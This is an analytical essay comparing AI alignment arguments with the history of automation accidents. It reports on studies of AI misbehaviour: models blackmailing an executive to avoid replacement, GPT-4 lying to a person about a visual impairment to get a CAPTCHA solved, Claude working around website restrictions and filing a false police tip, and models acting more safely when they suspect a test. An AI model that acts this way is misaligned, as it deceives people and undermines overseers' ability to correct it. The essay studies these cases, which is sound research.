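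The objection works against anyone who treats every good result as a sign of deception, but less well against the more modest claim that good behaviour in tests is not enough. Developers can examine a program's internal workings, whereas nobody can inspect God's reasons. They can also try to design tests that the program cannot distinguish from real use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a precondition that researchers can investigate separately: some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Experiments on AI agents have since begun to test this.

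Some older evidence comes from systems with no intelligence. Carlsmith recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, his program measured the organism's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and "play dead" there, then reproduced quickly outside it. When Ofria randomised the test conditions, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

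Playing dead would have been useless without the threat of deletion, so the organisms meet the definition of resistance to correction. They did this without planning, since repeatedly discarding whatever fails a test can be enough to produce something that passes without having the property being tested for. Carlsmith's distinction between passive damage and planning opponents therefore leaves out an important case.

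### Machines that nobody wrote

AI developers also select for good results. They choose the system's general structure, its size, the training process and the measure of success, and training then adjusts the system until it scores well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted", which MIRI (2025) lists among the core ideas it wants the public to understand.

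An investigator can read the rule that makes an autopilot change modes, and Boeing's engineers could find out exactly why MCAS kept pushing the nose down, but nobody can look up the equivalent rule in a language model. Carlsmith argues that bridges, planes and rockets became reliable partly because engineers designed them piece by piece from physical principles they understood. Developers lose that advantage when they search for a system that performs well without understanding how it does so.

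This argument explains why the four types of failure are hard to tell apart in AI. If a programmer had written down the objective of the agent that went to the coin's old position, researchers could have read it instead of inferring it from the agent's behaviour.

Training makes AI a new kind of problem only if readable logic was an important part of what made older machines safe. The history only partly supports this. Software that its designers could read still surprised the pilots Sarter and Woods tested, and Leveson traced most serious software accidents to bad requirements rather than coding errors. Carlsmith himself calls it an empirical question how much of the safety of other technologies came from understanding and how much from experiment.

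Learning also doesn't have to make a machine unreadable. Samuel's checkers program learned its weights, but it used only 16 at a time and he could print them out. Researchers in *interpretability* are trying to understand the internal workings of much larger systems. Carlsmith expects progress but doubts that it would remove the basic difficulty of predicting an agent that reasons much better than the people examining it. If he is right, training matters mainly because it makes the other problems harder to detect.

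### Space probes and the lack of a second attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). But they also rely on comparisons with older technology. According to the companion page *Resources for Chapter 10*, the book's tenth chapter, "A Cursed Problem", covers what makes an engineering problem hard and what people can learn from past hard problems.

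*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) sets out several of these comparisons at length ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). One is with the Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to weaken. Nobody could go and repair it, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. After that, the lander could not receive any more updates, including one to undo the mistake.

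Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, disappeared three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during 11 months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth but could not reproduce the whole journey.

Yudkowsky's third engineering example is the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, whose designers had a written theory of why it would not explode. One reader added that at least two people had calculated in classified reports how it could explode, and that the manuals therefore prohibited operators from getting close to those conditions. According to this reader, the control system did not display a value that the operators needed to follow this rule, and a computer in another building had to calculate it. If so, they had much the same problem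 as the operators Bainbridge described, who were responsible for a process without knowing its current state.

Yudkowsky uses these disasters to argue that AI is a harder problem. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics, spent years preparing for one mission and still lost the probe. AI developers understand their systems much less well, so he expects them to do worse. He compares them to medieval alchemists, who had many working recipes but could not predict which new ones would work. He suggests early metallurgists as a more polite comparison, but this helps his opponents a little, because metallurgists made useful alloys long before anyone understood crystal structure.

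The argument depends on part of the automation analogy being true, because a lost space probe is relevant only if we can learn about AI from the failures of older machinery. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI will fail in ways engineers have seen before, such as working in tests and breaking down in use, but reject the inference that engineers will be able to fix the fault and try again as usual.

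None of the space probes resisted correction. Viking 1 became impossible to correct only because people on Earth made a mistake, and its software did not predict what they would do. The probes are closer to the machines in Norbert Wiener's sentence about purpose, whose action is irrevocable. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to resist correction, which would remove the chance of a second attempt, but a wrong purpose in a fast and powerful enough system could also remove it.

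Carlsmith's 2021 report makes a similar point with an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. Unlike a bridge, a building that stored such a virus should be built to survive a nuclear attack, because even a small chance of releasing the virus would be too high.

Critics mostly accept that some mistakes would be final, but dispute how much people can learn beforehand. The comments on Yudkowsky's post quote several earlier replies. Christiano accused him of conflating the claim that people must succeed on the first critical attempt with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier attempts. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, pointed out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to study the problem.

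Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) defines the critical moment as the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. He explains that they do this by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough for the lessons to carry over.

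Yudkowsky denies saying that people can learn nothing in advance. He asks whether they will learn enough, and gives the Maginot Line as an example. France learned from the First World War and built an expensive line of forts to stop another sudden invasion. In 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where the French had calculated that an army would move slowly, and France could not go back to 1929 and build the line again.

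Readers raised a good objection to this example when they pointed out that Germany also had only one attempt and won. Having a single attempt makes mistakes more damaging, but it does not show that failure is likely. An AI system trying to take over might also get something wrong the first time. Spaceflight has examples on both sides, since Mars Observer failed on its first attempt and the moon landing succeeded.

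Another reader argued that succeeding once would not be enough either, because developers would go on to build more systems. Suppose that the first system capable of taking over has a 1 in 2 chance of causing a catastrophe, the next has a 1 in 3 chance, the one after that 1 in 4, and so on. Each is safer than the last, but the chance of surviving a hundred of them is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 100/101 = 1/101.

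If the risks instead fall as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving a hundred of them is slightly better than half. Safety has to improve quickly, not just steadily, for the total risk to stay bounded.

The main question is how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Several commenters noticed that the post does not try to measure this, and historical disasters cannot be used to measure it for AI. Testing whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next would give more useful evidence, though the last step, to a system that could take over, would remain untested. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he did not claim any of the difficulties he listed would be impossible for human science to solve given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he thinks people will not get those retries.

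### Whether misalignment is an accident

The loss of a space probe is plainly an accident, but alignment researchers have argued over whether the word also suits misaligned AI, partly because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had used it so broadly. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had already used the word this way in 1984. In an afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, he warned that people who let a servant decide how to achieve a goal expose themselves to accidents, and gave the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw as examples.

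Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to dividing existential risks ("x-risk") from AI into accidents and misuse. He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the harm and nobody was negligent, when the danger is painfully obvious and people are not taking it seriously enough. He thinks "misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world, and almost nobody does. He expects something in between, in which people accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He prefers the term *structural risk*, which draws attention to the incentives for developers to be less careful.

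Many who replied did not hear the word "accident" this way. John Wentworth associated it with obvious risks that nobody had dealt with, which he thought usually caused industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, lead author of the Google DeepMind paper on technical safety, pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse everyone, because it implies that no particular person or company was at fault. Steven Byrnes added that President Carter's commission on "the accident at Three Mile Island" assigned plenty of blame. Erich Grunewald recalled that Leveson defines an accident roughly as an unplanned and undesired loss.

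Krueger had some support from road safety, where, according to Olivier Coutu, specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody is to blame for a crash. Rob Bensinger objected instead that the word makes a catastrophe sound minor, like breaking a plate. But he also saw a problem with "recklessness" as a replacement, since researchers who do not feel reckless would assume the warning was about somebody else.

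Others want to use the word "accident" because it is familiar. A forum post titled *Proposal* recommends describing misalignment as an accident with heavy machinery. People who hear about "AI risk" often think first of criminals or hostile governments, and the comparison makes clear that the harm would be unintended. It also reminds them that nobody lets a factory run dangerous equipment just because its owner means well or an expert has a brilliant safety plan. One commenter replied that releasing a powerful machine with its own goals sounds more like a war than an accident, because the frightening part is that the enemy can act.

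These descriptions are compatible because "accident" describes what people intended and "war" describes how the machine behaves. If developers unintentionally built a system that resisted correction, the result would be an accident in Leveson's sense, but they would still face an opponent. All four types of failure can cause accidents in that sense, so calling misaligned AI an accident does not settle whether it is a new kind of problem.

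The choice of word affects which precautions seem natural. Krueger worries that "accident" makes people think developers only need to take more care, even though careful developers may lose out to competitors. The word can also make ordinary accident prevention seem sufficient. Laboratory testing is a sensible response to a machine that might break, but if the machine behaves differently in the laboratory than in use, developers also need methods from computer security.

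## Whether the two sides relied on the same evidence

In 1960 Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel drew opposite conclusions from the same checkers program. Writers on both sides now use many of the same accidents, but some of the best-known alignment texts barely use research on how people supervise machines. It is therefore about half right to say that the two sides ignored each other until the mid-2010s and then began to argue about the same cases. The sharpest disagreements are about experiments on AI models, which have no close counterpart in aviation.

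### What ten texts cite

Comparing reference lists is a rough way to check whether the two sides relied on the same evidence. The ten texts compared here come from both sides and date from 2016 or later. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it can show that a gap exists but not how wide it is across the field. Citations are also weak evidence, because an author can cite a work without using it or pick up an idea secondhand. For example, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, cite Russell's *Human Compatible*, which discusses Norbert Wiener, but they do not cite Wiener himself. Their paper is a useful test because they try to base the case for misalignment on evidence about neural networks, whereas earlier writers had mostly reasoned about ideal agents.

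The table covers six of the ten texts. One column combines Leveson with Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that accidents are inevitable.

| Text | Norbert Wiener | Bainbridge | Cockpit research | Perrow or Leveson | AI experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
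| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 (the paperclip game) | Yes | No | No | Leveson | Yes |
| Raji and Dobbe, 2020 | No | No | A related study | No | Yes |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ngo and colleagues, 2022 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Woods and Dekker on the 737 MAX | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Three of the alignment texts cite none of the older work, though they do mention aviation. Amodei and colleagues, who list 170 references, praise an "impressive and successful effort" to prove mathematically that an aircraft collision-avoidance system is safe, but add that such proofs are often not feasible for machine learning. Carlsmith cites a 2020 report by Will Hunt on how cautiously the aviation industry has adopted AI. Neither the proof nor the report is about how supervising a machine affects a pilot.

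The paperclip paper is the only one of the six that cites both Norbert Wiener and Leveson. It cites Leveson's 1993 investigation, with Clark Turner, of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. One of the machine's faults appeared only when experienced operators corrected an entry quickly, which the programmers had not allowed for. The link between the two literatures is slight, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the case in only one sentence, to support the point that wrong assumptions about users expose bugs.

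Nobody in the table cites Bainbridge, not even Woods and Dekker, who write about almost exactly her subject. Her absence from an alignment paper is therefore poor evidence that it was written without knowledge of automation research. The stronger evidence is that the alignment texts, except Raji and Dobbe's, cite nobody else who studied the same problem. Raji and Dobbe explain the Tesla driver's inattention with a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Victor Riley on how people use, misuse and abandon automation.

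"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is the work that the two sides most clearly share. At least five of the other nine texts cite it, some to build on it and some to criticize it. It gives the two sides a shared list of problems rather than shared evidence, since most of the examples on the list concern an imaginary cleaning robot.

### Texts that bring accident research to AI

The remaining four texts aim to apply lessons from earlier technologies to AI, so comparing which lessons they chose is more useful. Dobbe bases his chapter on Leveson's work. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute relies on the history of how technologies spread and how regulators responded when those technologies failed.

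Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use Perrow to argue that organisations cannot eliminate accidents and should focus on preventing them from becoming catastrophes. They describe AI developers as worse placed than nuclear engineers, who have a well-understood theory and components they can test to destruction. But they make this argument in a chapter on organisational risks and discuss AI systems that escape control in a separate one, so both views of AI failure can appear in the same paper without being connected.

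*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combines Perrow's theory with experiments on neural networks. It also describes adaptive controllers, an older kind of learning machine that is missing from most of this debate. Engineers built these controllers in the 1970s and 1980s to estimate how a system would respond and adjust themselves accordingly. Some worked well for a long time, then suddenly made the system oscillate before settling down again, which engineers called "bursting".

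An invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose that a heater's output is really 5 times its setting, and that the controller has held the setting at 10 for weeks, giving an output of 50. The correct rule, output = 5 × setting, fits these readings. So does output = 3 × setting + 20. While nothing changes, the controller can drift from the right rule to the wrong one without any error to warn it. If someone then asks for an output of 60, the controller working from the wrong rule chooses

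(60 − 20) / 3 ≈ 13.3,

and the real output jumps to about 67. The swing supplies the information that the quiet weeks did not, and the controller finds the right rule again.

This is a wrong model of the situation, invisible while the plant is calm. It also complicates the claim that AI is a new kind of problem because developers train it instead of writing its rules. Automatic machinery was already learning, and surprising engineers with what it learned, decades before language models. But the old controllers had only a few coefficients, so an engineer could print them out and see which had drifted.

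Williams and Yampolskiy also reviewed the 92 incidents then listed in a public database of AI failures. They found some malicious intent in eight, or about 9 per cent. The AI itself could be seen as the malicious party in only two, which were a video game whose computer opponents exploited a bug and a set of Wikipedia bots that kept undoing one another's edits. These figures favour the view that AI failures are mostly ordinary. But the database could include only failures that people had noticed and reported, and in 2021 few AI systems could act on their own for long enough to fail in less ordinary ways.

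### The same accidents, put to different uses

The two sides have cited the same accidents more often than the same sources. Their writers often choose the same disaster for different reasons, and they tend to leave out the details that would help the other side.

| Case | How writers use it | Type of failure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | Norbert Wiener: learning machines escape control. Samuel: they do only what people put in | None, since it played as intended | Wiener: Samuel could stop it and restore it. Samuel: people can specify something they do not intend |
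| Three Mile Island | Hendrycks and colleagues: small parts interact in ways nobody planned. Williams and Yampolskiy: extra instruments can mislead | None of the four exactly, since the crew had a false picture of the plant | Both: machines that choose their own actions |
| Chernobyl | Yudkowsky: a theory of safety can be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues: an unprepared crew ran a dangerous test | None of the four exactly, for the same reason | Yudkowsky: engineers modified the surviving reactors. Hendrycks and colleagues: some failures might allow no second attempt |
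| Flash Crash | Bostrom: simple programs interact badly. Narayanan and Kapoor: the failure led to new safeguards | Wrong purpose or wrong model of the situation, depending on the selling program's task | Narayanan and Kapoor: no program was trying to get round the safeguards |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Woods and Dekker: strong, silent automation acted on a false reading. Carlsmith: huge losses deter companies from selling unsafe machines | Wrong model of the situation, and operator's wrong model of the machine | Woods and Dekker: machines with bad objectives. Carlsmith: how the crews lost control |
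| Uber crash at Tempe | Raji and Dobbe: the company neglected its own safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor: the market punished a careless company | Wrong model of the situation, and operator's wrong model of the machine | Narayanan and Kapoor: correction is harder when nobody sees the failure |

Three Mile Island can support different lessons depending on which detail a writer picks. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a yellow maintenance tag that hung over a valve's indicator lights, so operators did not see that the valve was closed. This suggests that operators need to see more. Williams and Yampolskiy mention two pressure gauges that disagreed, which suggests that another display can make things worse. They apply this to AI systems that explain their own mistakes. They think a machine that only reports a fault may be easier to repair than one that gives a convincing but false explanation.

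The Chernobyl accident could not be undone, but engineers learned from it and modified other reactors of the same type, and the last reactor at the site ran until 2000. This limits Chernobyl's value as an example of an irretrievable failure, because Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI requires a failure that would prevent this kind of learning.

Writers' definitions put a smaller incident at OpenAI in different categories, even though the facts are simple. Researchers were training a language model to write helpful, uplifting text when they accidentally reversed the sign of its reward during a code cleanup. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody halted it. They treat this as an organisational accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "accident" for harm that people or machines cause without realising the consequences,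 and reserves "misalignment" for systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent, so the incident would also be an accident by its definitions. By Narayanan and Kapoor's definition it would be misalignment, because the system faithfully followed a faulty command.

In the terms used here, the reversed reward gave the model a wrong purpose. The error had the same effect as the change of sign that Samuel made deliberately for give-away checkers. The case also met the condition in Norbert Wiener's 1960 sentence, at least for one night, because the people who could have stopped the training did not know that they needed to.

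*The AI Risk Spectrum* compares this sort of mistake with the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft in 1962, which it attributes to a missing hyphen. The comparison is fair for the typing error but not for the supervision, because a safety officer was watching when Mariner 1's rocket went off course and destroyed it within minutes.

### Agreement without shared evidence

The two sides have also reached one important distinction by separate routes. Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways a trained system can fail in a new setting. It can become incompetent, which they call *capability misgeneralisation*, or it can competently pursue the wrong goal, which they call *goal misgeneralisation*. Their example is an agent rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was useful. In the test there were more keys than boxes,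 and the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

They explain why the distinction matters with an agent that has two learned parts. One is a model of what will happen next, which gives the probability of each new state after an action:

p(next state | current state, action).

One model predicts what happens next, and the other predicts the reward in each state. Improving the first should make the agent more competent, but if the second is wrong, the agent also gets better at pursuing the wrong thing. For example, if there are 30 keys and only 10 boxes to open, an agent that wrongly expects a reward for every key will pick up the 20 useless ones sooner if it is better at finding its way around.

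The same test separates Woods's literal-minded machine from Norbert Wiener's. A better sensor would have prevented the 737 MAX crashes but would not have helped the bottle factory's owner. Ngo and colleagues reached this distinction from work on toy games and neural networks, without citing any cockpit research. That is some reason to think the distinction is sound and not just one field's way of thinking.

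The idea that the two sides separated and later reunited fits the early period, when Norbert Wiener and Samuel plainly argued about one program. The ten texts don't cover the middle period, because none of them is older than 2016, but other works support a separation then. Sarter and Woods questioned pilots in the early 1990s, while Yudkowsky's 2007 essay used an imaginary time machine. For much of that period, though, aviation researchers had hardly any AI safety literature to draw on. Amodei and colleagues cite an early exception, a 1994 "call to arms" in which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that robots must not harm people.

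Overlap becomes visible in the mid-2010s, with Bostrom's use of the Flash Crash in 2014 and the references to Norbert Wiener and Leveson in 2016. It has grown unevenly since then. Some writers on both sides now draw on Perrow, Leveson and the famous disasters. But Carlsmith in 2021 and Ngo and colleagues in 2022 wrote two of the most careful statements of the alignment case without using any of that research. They may not have needed it, since their main concern is a machine that resists correction, and Perrow and the cockpit researchers did not study such machines.

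### Blackmail in an invented company

Experiments on AI models are now the most important evidence in this dispute. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. They gave each model an office job at a fictional firm, with access to the firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose him.

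Many of the models did so in most of their 100 runs, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (96 per cent each), GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta (80 per cent each), and DeepSeek-R1 (79 per cent). Newer models have since replaced all five. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and Anthropic reported that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

People who regard AI failures as ordinary can reasonably explain this result. The researchers told the model to pursue a goal, put an obstacle in its way, and supplied only one piece of information that would remove the obstacle. The model was trained on many stories in which a secret like this turns out to be important, so it may simply have continued the story. On this view, the result is closer to a system given the wrong purpose, or to a badly designed office, than to a machine with a will to survive, since a real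 company would not give a new employee unrestricted access to everyone's email.

Those who see a new kind of problem can point to variations of the experiment. The models almost never misbehaved when the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, but some still resorted to blackmail when the replacement would have had the same goal. That is hard to explain as literal obedience, because a model that pursued only its assigned goal should have no reason to resist an equally good successor that would pursue it too.

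The blackmail counts as resistance to correction under the definition used in this history, because the prospect of a person intervening led the models to act in ways that worked against the intervention. As with the imaginary thermostat, this conclusion doesn't require a wish to survive. It also doesn't show how often the behaviour would appear in an ordinary office, and on that question the sceptics have the stronger argument.

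Two further results bear on which reading is right. Explicit instructions against blackmail made it much less common but did not stop it, so unclear instructions were only part of the cause. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test.

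That difference counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with a story, since it should then have played along at least as readily when it believed the situation was fictional. It also suggests that tests may make models look safer than they are. But the runs were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Whatever led the model to suspect a test in some runs may also have led it to think harder about right and wrong, and the two effects cannot be separated in these figures.

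### What chimpanzees can teach about AI experiments

A few weeks later, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticized this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). The paper compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn language.

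Early attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language produced striking anecdotes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". She might have invented a name for the swan, or just signed for the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of his apparent sentences followed prompts from his teachers, who had wanted to see language and had not noticed how much they were helping him.

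Summerfield and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the ape research that they think studies of AI scheming should avoid. The ape researchers attributed human traits to their subjects too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield and colleagues recommend ways to make research on scheming more rigorous, but they do not argue that AI systems could never scheme.

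A story in Ngo and colleagues shows why the objection about anecdotes has force. An early version of GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA. It reasoned that it should not reveal what it was, and told the person that it had a visual impairment. Ngo and colleagues offer this as an early sign of *situational awareness*, the ability to use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing actions. They acknowledge that some of their examples came from prompts that encouraged models to reason about themselves. Readers who don't know how much the prompt contributed can't judge how much the story shows about the model, and the story of Washoe and the swan is hard to judge for much the same reason.

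They also report that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of a set of difficult questions about topics such as how developers had built and trained it. This is better evidence than a single story, but a model that can answer such questions may not use the answers when it acts. Sarter found that a pilot can recite how the automatic throttles work and still forget about them during an aborted take-off.

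Some of the objections apply to *Agentic Misalignment* more than others. The complaint about anecdotes mostly doesn't apply, because the researchers ran each scenario many times and compared it with versions in which the motive was absent. The complaint about human traits is stronger, since "blackmail" and "self-preservation" both suggest an inner life that the experiment did not measure. The lack of a theory is probably the most serious problem. Unless researchers work out beforehand how a model would behave if it were story-telling, obeying or resisting, they can make almost any result fit all three explanations.

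Nim's teachers were deliberately teaching him language, but AI researchers may teach models to make threats without meaning to, because the training text includes discussions of dangerous AI. A model might imitate the machine in those discussions, much as Nim copied his teachers. This would weaken the claim that the behaviour arose from the model's own objective, but the threat could still harm the person who received it.

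### Claude on real websites

Critics of laboratory tests often say that invented companies are a poor guide to real ones. Anthropic partly answered them on 9 October 2026 with *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, by Anthropic's account, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

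Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, both from that month, describe one of these cases. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In its report, Anthropic called the impact of the unintended actions minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

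Much of this looks like ordinary automation trouble. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent that has learned to get past error messages and broken pages may treat a restriction as another obstacle. It may also misunderstand its situation, for example by mistaking a real website for part of an exercise. The delay that the Philadelphia police complained about also suggests weak supervision, since people cannot correct an action they have not noticed.

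The other reading starts from the fact that people impose restrictions to control the agent. An autopilot doesn't look for another way to act when its crew blocks the first one. If AI agents routinely get around restrictions, people can correct them only when the agents fail to find a way around, and agents become more likely to find one as they improve.

These incidents seem to support the ordinary reading better. Working around a barrier does not by itself amount to resisting correction, since an agent that pushes past every obstacle in the same way is not responding to the prospect of intervention. But Anthropic's report weakens the reassuring argument that models misbehave only when researchers build an elaborate trap for them.

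Anthropic's decision to suspend internet access cannot settle the matter either. Cutting off access protects websites whether the agent is confused, too persistent or resisting its supervisors. This makes it a sensible precaution while the cause is uncertain, but it also means that its success would not show which kind of agent it had contained.

### Observations that would separate the readings

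Researchers could learn more by changing one part of a situation at a time. The four types of failure predict different results.

| Suspected failure | Change that should end it or greatly reduce it | Change that should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong purpose | An objective that rules out the harmful act | More accurate information about the situation |
| Wrong model of the situation | More accurate information about the situation | Whether anyone is able to intervene |
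| Operator's wrong model of the machine | Clearer displays and a clear list of what the agent may do | Whether the agent expects to be stopped |
| Resistance to correction | Removing the prospect of intervention | Clearer displays for the supervisor |

Real cases may be mixtures, so an experiment should vary the instructions and the prospect of intervention together. Suppose researchers give an agent the same task under four conditions and count how often it takes a forbidden action. Both sets of results below are invented.

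| Instructions | Ordinary pattern: supervisor can stop it | Ordinary pattern: supervisor cannot | Resistance pattern: supervisor can stop it | Resistance pattern: supervisor cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 40% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Clear | 2% | 2% | 30% | 2% |

In the ordinary pattern, clear instructions almost eliminate the failure, and having a supervisor who can intervene makes no difference. In the resistance pattern, clear instructions help a little, but most of the failures occur only when there is a supervisor to work against. An experimenter who tried only vague instructions with a supervisor present would see a 40 per cent failure rate in both cases and could not tell them apart.

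The number of runs matters too. With 100 runs in each condition, the difference between 30 and 2 per cent has a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 100) ≈ 0.048,

or about 5 percentage points. A gap of 28 points is nearly six times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The gap between 40 and 30 per cent is only about one and a half times its standard error, and the experimenters would need several hundred more runs before relying on it.

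Varying whether the agent has reason to think someone is watching would also help. An agent that behaves well only when observed would be a serious concern for anyone who relies on tests. But a notice about monitoring also reminds the agent that somebody cares about the rule. To separate these effects, researchers could compare a notice about monitoring with a plain reminder of the rule. They could also compare an observer who can stop the agent with one who can only watch. If the reminder works as well as the notice, the agent probably needed clearer instructions.

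Researchers could make a similar comparison for incidents like those on real websites by testing how an agent responds to a broken page and to a page where a person has refused permission. If it keeps going equally often on both, it is probably failing to tell a refusal from a fault. If it stops at the broken page but works around the refusal and omits the refusal from its report, that ordinary explanation becomes much harder to defend.

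Better results on such tests would not necessarily mean that a model had improved. Ngo and colleagues warn that penalising misbehaviour can teach a model which kinds of misbehaviour go unnoticed. If a company trained a model on the blackmail scenario until the threats stopped, it would have to test it on quite different scenarios, not used in training, to find out whether the model had improved or had only become subtler in its misbehaviour.
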